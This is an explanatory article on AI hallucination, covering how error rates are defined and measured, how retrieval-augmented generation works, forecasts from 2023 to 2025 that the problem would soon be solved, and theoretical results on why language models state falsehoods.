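# Promised fixes for AI hallucination and the error rates measured since

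## What is claimed, what is measured, and how retrieval works

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of writing, that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their text is fluent whether or not it is true. When an AI system presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, researchers and vendors call it a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers then applied it to summaries containing details that the original article lacked. Later, when models began answering questions without a source text, the term also came to cover factual errors.

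"Hallucination" now covers two kinds of error. A factuality error is a false statement about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that credits Thomas Edison, rather than Alexander Graham Bell, with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness error is a statement that the source text given to the model does not support, whether or not it is true. In another example from that survey, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the region's "mountain ranges". The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes the same distinction between source knowledge and world knowledge. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, calls errors about the world "open-domain" hallucinations and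 departures from a given text "closed-domain" hallucinations.

An answer can be true and still contradict the source the model was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, the reply is true but contradicts the passage. A researcher who studies summaries might mark it wrong, while one who studies general knowledge might mark it right. Conversely, a summary that repeats a newspaper's wrong date is faithful to its source but false. Liu and colleagues want every test to state what it treats as true, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. Otherwise, they argue, it is hard to know what a 40% reduction in hallucinations means, or whether it would carry over to another setting.

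Definitions also differ on whether a hedged wrong answer counts as a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements and separates them from abstentions, where a model declines to answer or replies "I don't know". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for confident errors. They exclude even a wrong guess that opens with "I am not sure but maybe", because the warning gives the reader a reason to check. Only about a third of the papers they audited define hallucination that way. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose graders mark a wrong answer as wrong "even if the contradiction is hedged". A developer who trained a model to hedge all its guesses would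 therefore lower its hallucination rate under Kim and colleagues' definition without improving its SimpleQA score.

### Forecasts, product claims and release claims

A forecast is a claim about what will be true by some date. In April 2024 Raza Habib, cofounder of the London startup Humanloop, told a conference panel that he was optimistic about solving hallucination. When pressed on how long it would take, he answered "Within a year", as Royle reported in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024). Checking such a forecast requires a date, a measure and a threshold for "solved", and Habib gave only the date.

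A product claim describes something already on sale. The legal publisher LexisNexis (2023) announced on October 25 that its research tool Lexis+ AI was generally available in the US, with "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read narrowly, the phrase means only that each link should lead to a real document, not that the document supports the sentence beside it. In the same press release, LexisNexis made the much weaker claim that the tool "minimizes the risk of invented content". The legal technology company Casetext made a broader claim for its assistant CoCounsel, that it "does not make up facts". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected these statements in *Hallucination-Free?* and observed that marketing material often leaves "hallucination" undefined, so buyers cannot tell which risks a tool reduces. One counterexample should be enough to refute an absolute claim, but only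 once the vendor has defined what counts as a hallucination.

A release claim compares a new model with an older one. When it launched *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in internal tests on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance. Such a claim can be true without showing how often the new model is wrong. A fall from 40 false statements per hundred to 19 is a reduction of 52.5%, and so is a fall from 4 to 1.9. OpenAI also did not state whether it had compared the number of false claims or their share of all claims. That matters because it described the new model's answers as tighter and less verbose, and shorter answers usually contain fewer claims, true or false.

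### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do on a test, at its best or on average, while reliability is how consistently and predictably it does so in use. Developers' headline scores mostly describe capability, and developers sometimes acknowledge this. OpenAI noted on the launch page for its GPT-6 Astra model that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", as Forlini reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

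Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They divide it into four parts:

- consistency, or getting the same result when the same task is run again;
- robustness, or holding up when the wording of a request changes or a tool breaks;
- predictability, or giving signs of confidence that match actual success;
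- safety, which they use narrowly to mean that failures do limited harm.

Predictability includes calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence.

Two assistants with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. For example, two imaginary assistants might each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. One fails on the same ten questions every time, all of them about tax, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question. Users can learn not to ask the first about tax, but they can't predict which questions the second will get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency captures this difference. Testers run each task many times, note the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. The value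 is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The first assistant scores 1 and the second scores 0.64.

Forecasters and companies selling AI products tend to promise reliability, since a lawyer or a patient wants to know whether the particular answer they are reading is sound, but companies tend to report averages when they release a model.

### Error rates and their denominators

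A hallucination rate is a fraction, and the organisations that publish such rates use different denominators. The simplest case is a test of short questions with one right answer each, where C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and A the number of abstentions. In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
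|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers over all questions | W / (C + W + A) | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Wrong answers over attempted answers | W / (C + W) | 20 / 80 = 25% |
| Wrong answers over non-correct responses | W / (W + A) | 20 / 40 = 50% |

Published hallucination rates use three different denominators. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. Wei and colleagues report the share "correct given attempted", and subtracting it from 100% gives wrong answers as a share of attempted answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, a knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide wrong answers by all non-correct responses. They grade some answers as partly correct, such as "25" where the exact figure is 24.8, and count these in the denominator but not in the numerator.

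Dividing wrong answers by all questions shows how often a person who asks something will get a false answer. Dividing them by attempts shows how far to trust an answer the model has given. Dividing them by non-correct responses shows how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it does not give the right one. This last rate can look alarming even for a very good model. A model with 98 right answers, 2 wrong ones and no abstentions is wrong on 2% of questions but has a rate of 100% over non-correct responses.

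Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can improve while all of these rates get worse. Suppose the model in the example guesses on the 20 questions it had declined to answer and gets 4 right. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, but its wrong answers rise from 20 to 36, which is 36% of all questions, 36% of attempts and 100% of non-correct responses. Some testers therefore publish a net score that subtracts points for errors. The index that Jackson and colleagues use adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and scales the result to run from −100 to 100. Guessing lowers the model's score on this index from 40 to 28. Wei and colleagues suggest varying the penalty by use. With a penalty of nine points per error, a model would need to be right on at least 90% of its attempts to avoid a negative score.

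Long answers need other units, because a single response may contain dozens of statements.

- Claim-level rate = wrong claims / all claims
- Response-level rate = responses with at least one error / all responses

If 100 responses contain 20 claims each, and 100 of the 2,000 claims are false, the claim-level rate is 5%. The response-level rate, the share of responses with at least one false claim, depends on how the false claims are distributed. It is also 5% if five responses contain all of them, 100% if every response contains one, and about 64% if they fall at random. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document reporting tests of the model at its release, uses both units. It counts minor and major errors at the claim level, but only major ones at the response level. The same section also uses "hallucination rate" for the share of all SimpleQA questions answered incorrectly.

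Testers also have to decide what counts as a claim and whether it is true. They often leave both decisions to a model grader, a language model that judges another model's statements, and the grader's mistakes affect the measured rate. The rate also depends on the questions. SimpleQA includes only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, so the set is hard by design. Because of all these choices, rates for one model can differ tenfold between tests.

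### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A model that answers from memory has only what training left in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. They joined a retriever, which finds passages, to a generator, which writes the answer. For a question x, an answer y and passages z, one version of their system computes

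p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the top-ranked passages. The term p(z | x) is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage. The term p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator gives to the answer when it has both the question and that passage as input. A good passage makes a good answer more likely. Nothing in the formula restricts the answer to what the passages contain, and the generator's own memory stays in play throughout.

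Search assistants extend this plan. In these products, a language model searches the web and writes an answer, usually with citations. A typical assistant works in six steps.

1. Decide whether to search. Lewis and colleagues' system fetched passages for every question. In a chatbot the choice often falls to the model, and OpenAI listed better choices about when to search among the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant. Jackson and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated models may search needlessly or skip a search they need.
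2. Write the query. The model turns the user's question into search terms, which takes some knowledge of the subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the benchmark, has the example of a question about "MCP", short for Model Context Protocol. A model that expands the letters to "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.
3. Rank the results. Many retrievers convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers and put the closest matches first. Close in wording may still be irrelevant. In law, as Magesh and colleagues point out, a passage can resemble the question and come from the wrong jurisdiction or the wrong decade.
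4. Read. The software places the top results, or extracts from them, in the model's input along with the question. Whatever ranked too low or fell outside the extract is lost to the answer.
5. Compose. The model writes from the documents and from memory together, and the two can conflict. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. The retrieved page explains that the place is fictional and has no real capital, and the model names one anyway.
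6. Cite. The system attaches sources to its statements. A link can lead to a real document that does not support the sentence, and Magesh and colleagues count a false assertion of support as a hallucination in its own right.

An agent, a model that takes several steps with tools to complete a task, may repeat this loop many times, and a mistake in one round can become part of the input to the next.

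There were sensible reasons to expect retrieval to cure hallucination. Magesh and colleagues compare it to answering with the book open. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without documents has to rely on memory. Memory may be enough for a famous case, but for an obscure one the model may give a plausible but wrong year. With retrieval, the system looks the case up in a legal database and gives the model the date. Lewis and colleagues also argued that people can revise, expand and inspect a collection of documents far more easily than a model's parameters. They can add a new fact by adding a document instead of retraining the model, and readers who doubt an answer can check its source.

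Vendors built on this reasoning. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen presented retrieval on behalf of LexisNexis as one of the techniques that help language models "minimise hallucination". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, went further in February 2024, claiming that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's research tool, as quoted by Magesh and colleagues. The reasoning holds as long as the search finds a true and relevant document and the answer keeps to it. If the search fails, the model relies on its memory or on a misleading page. If the search finds a good page but the answer strays from it, the answer contains a faithfulness error despite citing a source.

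## Forecasts that hallucination would soon be solved, 2023 to 2025

In April 2023 the American programme *60 Minutes* showed Google's new chatbot, Bard, answering a question about inflation. Bard described a book called *The Inflation Wars: A Modern History* by the MIT economist Peter Temin, who studies inflation but never wrote that book. It also listed other economics titles that do not exist. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the programme that such errors were "expected" and that "No one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problems", as Daniel (2023) reported in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says 'hallucination problems' still plague A.I. tech*. Pichai called it "a matter of intense debate" whether anyone would solve them, and said only that he thought his team would make progress. Two months later, the heads of two other AI companies predicted when the problems would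 be solved.

### Suleyman's forecast and Marcus's bet

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, wrote on X that the hallucinations of large language models would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz quotes the replies in *AI gets accurate*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, answered, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of language models, said he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and had heard nothing back. He invited Yudkowsky to double it. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive who founded the search engine Neeva, asked Suleyman for relevant papers and remarked that a model's output is only as good as its input.

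Marcus later said that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as "model still goofs 20% of the time". Marcus replied that nobody who provides news, biography or medical information can make things up that often. He wrote that if the big technology companies could do no better, the law should hold them responsible for all their errors.

The 20% figure comes from Marcus, who was arguing against the forecast, and Crovitz does not quote Suleyman's own definition. If Marcus reported it correctly, the forecast was much weaker than it sounded, since few readers would say that a 20% error rate meant hallucination was "largely eliminated". It is also unclear whether the 20% is a share of questions, long answers or single claims. On an easy enough set of questions, a 2023 model could already have met the threshold when Suleyman posted. The deadline is ambiguous too, because "by 2025" can mean before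 the year began or before it ended. Nothing in the thread shows that Suleyman accepted the bet, and some months later Crovitz still called it "proposed".

### Altman in Delhi

In the same month, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took a question in New Delhi from Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist there who had worked for years on getting AI systems to invent South Asian recipes. Bagler said hallucinations might still be acceptable in ChatGPT but were a serious problem in a recipe. Altman replied that "we will get the hallucination problem to a much, much better place", and that it would take "a year and a half, two years. Something like that." He added that "at that point we won't still talk about these". O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*, described the answer as optimism, "if not an outright commitment". Altman's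 forecast, made in June 2023, was for some time between December 2024 and June 2025.

Altman forecast a lower error rate without saying how much lower. He also forecast that people would stop discussing the problem, which could happen either because the models had improved or because people had grown used to the mistakes. He thought part of the remedy was for models to learn when a user wants creativity and when the user wants "perfect accuracy". He told the same audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

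### Those who expected no complete fix

Emily Bender, a linguist who directs the Computational Linguistics Laboratory at the University of Washington, told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable." She reasoned that a language model computes how likely different strings of words are, given the text in its training data. Translation and transcription programs use these likelihoods to make their output read more like typical text, but their content comes from the original document or recording. A chatbot uses the likelihoods to produce whole new passages, one plausible word after another. Bender therefore argued that a chatbot makes everything up and is correct only "by chance". She accepted that developers could tune models to be right more often, but she expected failures to remain, probably on obscure points where a reader is less likely to notice them.

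The phrase "by chance" goes too far if it means that accuracy is luck, because a model trained on mostly accurate writing about a subject will produce true sentences about it far more often than random guessing would. Bender's prediction about the remaining errors does not depend on that phrase, and it matters more for anyone tracking error rates. If she is right, the error rate can fall while each remaining error becomes more dangerous, because fewer readers catch it.

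Altman predicted a large improvement and Bender denied that errors would disappear, so both could be right about the rates. They disagreed about whether a much-improved model would be good enough for the uses companies had in mind. Bender attributed the problem to "the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases", which a lower error rate does not remove if the proposed use is, for instance, medical advice without a doctor.

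Some people in the industry were closer to Bender than to Altman. Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told O'Brien that no model at the time was free of hallucination. Models are designed to predict the next word, she said, and "there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately". She did not say what that rate was or how low it might go. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper AI, whose software helps marketing firms write pitches, called hallucinations "an added bonus" because his customers got ideas from them. He didn't expect an easy fix, but he was counting on companies like Google to put money and effort into the problem. He thought the models would keep improving but might not become perfect. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in July 2023 that AI models could learn "over time" to tell fact from fiction, but he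 set no date. He cited a 2022 paper from OpenAI as promising work.

### Three months, or the year 2024

The shortest deadline, three months, is known only from Marcus's recollection. In a May 2025 interview with the news agency AFP, which The Star published as *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, he recalled that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, "bet me any amount of money that hallucinations would go away in three months". By his account, Marcus offered $100,000 and Hoffman would not take the bet. The article includes no reply from Hoffman. Marcus also has a position to defend, since he favours a different approach, neurosymbolic AI, which tries to rebuild human logic instead of relying only on training with vast amounts of data. If the exchange happened as he remembers it, the three months ended by the end of March 2024.

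Gordon Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, was more cautious. He predicted that "2024 will be the year when the generative AI models begin to stop confabulating", or making things up. NewsGuard's staff had tested ChatGPT and Bard with a sample of well-known false stories from its database, and the chatbots spread the falsehoods between 80% and 98% of the time. The tests were deliberate attempts to draw out falsehoods, so these rates do not show how often ordinary questions got false answers.

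Crovitz based his optimism on financial incentives. He argued that social media companies earn advertising revenue from misinformation that keeps people engaged. AI developers, in his account, earn much of their revenue by licensing tools to companies and governments that insist on trustworthy information, so they have "every incentive to fix the problem". He also thought the means already existed. Microsoft had licensed ratings and a catalogue of false claims from NewsGuard, Crovitz's own company, for its assistant Copilot. He wrote that Copilot often cited highly rated sources and identified catalogued claims as false. But a catalogue of known falsehoods is little help against an error that a model produces for the first time. The incentive gives developers a reason to try, but it doesn't show that they would succeed within a year. His wording was also so loose that almost any improvement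 in 2024 would count as beginning to stop.

### Habib's argument from calibration

Of these forecasters, only Raza Habib gave a technical reason why the problem should be easy. He has a doctorate in machine learning and was a research intern at Google before founding Humanloop, which developed more efficient ways to train large language models. His forecast, given on April 16, 2024, at the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference in London, was "Within a year", which meant by April 2025.

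His argument, as Royle quotes it, depends on the order of three training stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a narrower set of examples. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.

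1. Before developers tune a model on human preferences, it is "surprisingly well calibrated". Ask how confident it is in an answer, and its confidence "correlates really well" with whether the answer is true.
2. The model has therefore already learned something about which of its answers are reliable. In Habib's words, "the knowledge is kind of there already".
3. Training on human preferences makes the model more steerable, meaning better at doing what users ask, but it undoes the calibration.
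4. Developers therefore do not have to invent a way for models to recognise their own errors. They have to preserve an ability that their own training removes, which should be "much easier".

Suppose a well-calibrated pre-trained model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and another 100 with 50% confidence. About 95 of the first hundred and 50 of the second will be right. If a developer had the product mark or withhold the less confident answers, users would see about 5 unmarked errors instead of 55. They would also lose about 50 correct answers, or get them only with a warning, because calibration adds no new facts. Habib's approach therefore leads to fewer confident falsehoods and more abstentions or hedged replies, which solves hallucination only if hedged errors don't count as hallucinations. Whether preference training really destroys calibration, and whether developers can preserve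 it, are questions for the theory of why models state falsehoods.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it gives a reason to think the problem is tractable but doesn't support the predicted date. Fortune then ran a headline saying that hallucinations "will be solvable within a year", which is a weaker claim than that they will be solved by then.

Habib also thought the deadline mattered less than it seemed. He told the panel that designers already build products that tolerate faults. Google's search engine returns a ranked list of links instead of a single answer, and the search assistant Perplexity returns citations, so users can check what they read. He said that if people want AI to create new knowledge, models will have to act as "conjecture machines" that propose strange ideas for something else to filter. Like Altman and Orlick, he saw some invention as useful in creative work.

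### Later forecasts and revisions

In March 2024, answering questions after a talk, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called hallucination solvable and described a remedy much like retrieval. "The AI shouldn't just answer; it should do research first", he said, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2024). He was less confident that November at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He said people still had to decide for themselves whether an answer was hallucinated, and the industry needed to reach a point where "the answer that you get, you largely trust", which he put "several years away", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*. In the meantime, he said, "we have to keep increasing our computation", which runs on chips that Nvidia sells.

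Huang has since said that "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating", according to The Decoder, which calls the statement Huang's own hallucination. His earlier remark in Hong Kong at least described what success would look like for a user, although he did not specify what error rate "largely trust" would allow.

Suleyman, by then running Microsoft AI, revised his forecast on January 1, 2025, the first day his original deadline could be said to have passed. In *Agents of action*, a short essay in the New Year collection *Happy New Year! Hopes For 2025* (2025), he called hallucination "a critical blocker for widespread adoption of AI" and did not mention his earlier prediction. He no longer expected companies to eliminate hallucinations entirely, but wrote that "by this time next year, we won't be fussing about them as much". He expected this to come from many small gains in models,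 retrieval and grounding (tying answers to sources), not from a single technical advance.

In the essay, Suleyman also predicted that on most topics, talking to an AI would be "at least as reliable as using a search engine and probably more so". He gave no error rate, but a tester could give the same questions to people using a search engine and people using an assistant, then compare how often each group ends up with a false belief. This standard is more useful than "largely eliminated" because someone choosing between the two tools needs that comparison.

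Looking back on 2025, Marcus wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 "was underwhelming, and didn't solve hallucinations". He judged 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for the year correct, but that self-assessment needs the same outside check as the optimists' forecasts.

### A forecasting question with a number in it

Metaculus is a website where people submit probabilities for future events and are scored for accuracy. On June 12, 2023, the same month as Suleyman's post and Altman's visit to Delhi, the site opened the question *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023). The baseline was GPT-4 at its release, and the deadline was June 30, 2025. An LLM is a large language model, and an API lets other software use one.

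The combined forecast on Metaculus was 80% when 47 people had taken part. It had fallen to 10% by the time 65 had taken part, and the question resolved as "No".

The site's scoring gives an idea of how long the optimism lasted. For a yes-or-no question, the baseline score at any moment is

100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that actually occurred. Metaculus averages this over the life of the question. A forecaster who stays at 50% throughout scores 0. The community scored −85.7, the same as a forecaster who had stayed at about 72% for "Yes" throughout. The combined forecast must therefore have been high for much of the two years, and the drop to 10% came too late to make up for it.

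In a companion question opened on the same day, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy*. The community's forecast was November 16, 2024, but the question resolved to May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. The significant improvement therefore came six months earlier than forecasters expected, although they had been too optimistic about a fivefold one.

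A model could also meet the fixed threshold that Marcus attributed to Suleyman, a 20% error rate, and still miss a relative one. If GPT-4 had been wrong on 30% of the questions in some test, a later model with a 15% error rate would meet the fixed threshold but not a fivefold reduction, which would require 6%.

### Which forecasts anyone could score

The table gives the latest reasonable reading of each deadline, any threshold that came with it, and what a scorer would have to add.

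| Forecast | Latest deadline | Threshold given | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, June 2023 | End of 2025 | 20% errors, according to Marcus | A test and a denominator |
| Altman, June 2023 | June 2025 | "Much, much better" | A measure and a size of improvement |
| Hoffman, 2023, as Marcus recalls | End of March 2024 | Hallucinations "go away" | Confirmation of the wording |
| Crovitz, for 2024 | End of 2024 | Models "begin to stop" | A measure and a minimum improvement |
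| Habib, April 2024 | April 2025 | None | A definition of "solved" |
| Jensen Huang, November 2024 | None | Answers people "largely trust" | A date and a measure of trust |
| Suleyman, January 2025 | Start of January 2026 | As reliable as a search engine on most topics | A side-by-side test |
| Metaculus, June 2023 | June 30, 2025 | Five times fewer hallucinations than GPT-4 | Nothing; resolved "No" |

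Hoffman's reported words are the easiest to check, because a single confident falsehood from a leading model after March 2024 would refute them, but nobody can be sure he used them. Both of Suleyman's forecasts can be scored once someone picks a fair test. Altman's and Crovitz's can be judged on little more than direction. Huang's "several years" has no clear end.

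## Theory: why language models state falsehoods and whether they must

Whether hallucination can be solved depends partly on why it happens. The fullest published explanation is the 2025 paper behind OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate*. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI wrote the paper with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The paper attributes such answers first to pre-training and then to the way developers test models afterwards.

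### From writing statements to judging them

A model that writes only true statements must in some sense separate true candidates from false ones. Writing only true statements should therefore be at least as hard as sorting statements into valid and invalid. The paper turns this intuition into a theorem about base models, which have only been pre-trained.

1. Take a finite set of plausible statements and split it into valid statements, V, and errors, E. Assume that the training text contains no errors.
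2. Set a sorting test, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid. Half the test statements come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as the sorter. Label a statement valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise.
4. Compare the sorter's mistakes with the errors that the model itself writes.

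The sorter can go wrong in two ways. It may accept an error as valid. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|, so it counts at least twice as heavily in the model's writing. The sorter may also reject valid statements because the model gives them too little probability. If the model produces low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text, something has to fill that share of its output. Valid statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of it, and errors fill the rest. Together, these two cases give

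error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of real text and the share of the model's output that lie above the threshold in step 3. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a gap could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text badly and its δ would be large.

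### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to sort correct statements from incorrect ones when the data has a pattern, as spelling does, but not when it has none, as with birthdays. Suppose a training set contains a very large number of statements about birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the set. The paper calls this share the singleton rate. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further birthday statements would therefore concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated base model produces such statements about as often as they occur, but for each new person only one of 365 dates is right, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

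The exact bound subtracts some corrections. With N training examples it holds with at least 99% probability, and for birthdays it is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million.

This minimum applies to a narrow class of facts. Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries appear many times in training text, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to get them wrong. It doesn't explain invented book and article titles either, since publications usually appear in several places. The paper attributes some other errors to models representing a problem badly. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because language models process text in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons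 step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models can avoid errors like this, but they can't recover a birthday that was missing from the training data.

The theorem extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which left out prompts and the option of abstaining. Their example is a post about what someone ate for lunch, where, and why. If half of all such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it generates. Kalai and Vempala assume that documents are independent, that each contains at most one such fact, that all these facts are true, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in their framework is simply something that belongs to the body of documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates"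 whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks.

The title of the 2023 paper is stronger than its result. Kalai and Vempala write that readers should not take the title to mean that hallucination is inevitable, because training after the first stage can reduce it.

### Why guessing survives later training

The second half of OpenAI's paper addresses why later training has not removed these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever its guess has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

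The remedy is to charge for errors. Choose a confidence threshold t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtract t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score of a guess at 30% confidence | Average score of a guess at 80% confidence |
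|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and his co-authors want benchmarks to state the threshold in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it, as students do when they know how an exam is marked. A few hallucination tests already penalise wrong answers, but they think adding more such tests would change little while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that reply below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

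Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added experiments on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA in a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested a simple fix on four leading models of the time by having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. The fix reduced both errors and accuracy for all four. Gemini 3 Pro went from 71% correct to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix. With a penalty of one point per error, however, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the questions stated a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models without the fix scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

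Two small OpenAI models were compared with no scoring rule in the prompt. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that telling GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, without changing the model, raised its correct answers to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and more than tripled its error rate to 76.7%.

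These experiments show that accuracy scores reward guessing and that how readily a model guesses can be changed, but they don't measure how much of the hallucination in commercial products comes from developers trying to raise those scores. GPT-5-mini's many abstentions suggest that OpenAI had already accepted a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors.

### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

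Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the theory of computation to reach a stronger conclusion. Their proof is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It uses a table with a row for each model in a list that a program could generate, including every stage of each model's training, and a column for each possible question. They define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the list is then wrong at least once. A variation makes each of them wrong on infinitely many questions.

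The proof holds for any architecture and any amount of training data, but it assumes that each question has exactly one correct output, and it counts a single mismatch anywhere as hallucination. The "truth" is a function constructed to differ from every model in the list. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the argument, states that it needs a ground truth defined outside the set of models. Xu and colleagues do give natural examples of questions that no model can always answer, such as whether one statement in first-order logic follows from another. They also acknowledge that their theorem does not account for errors on problems within a model's computing ability. Most of the errors that users complain about, including wrong birthdays, are of this kind.

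Infinitely many errors can also be too rare to matter. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept a version of the inevitability theorem but also prove that the probability of hallucination can be brought arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs will be. The proof doesn't show that any developer has, or could collect, enough data for the questions people actually ask.

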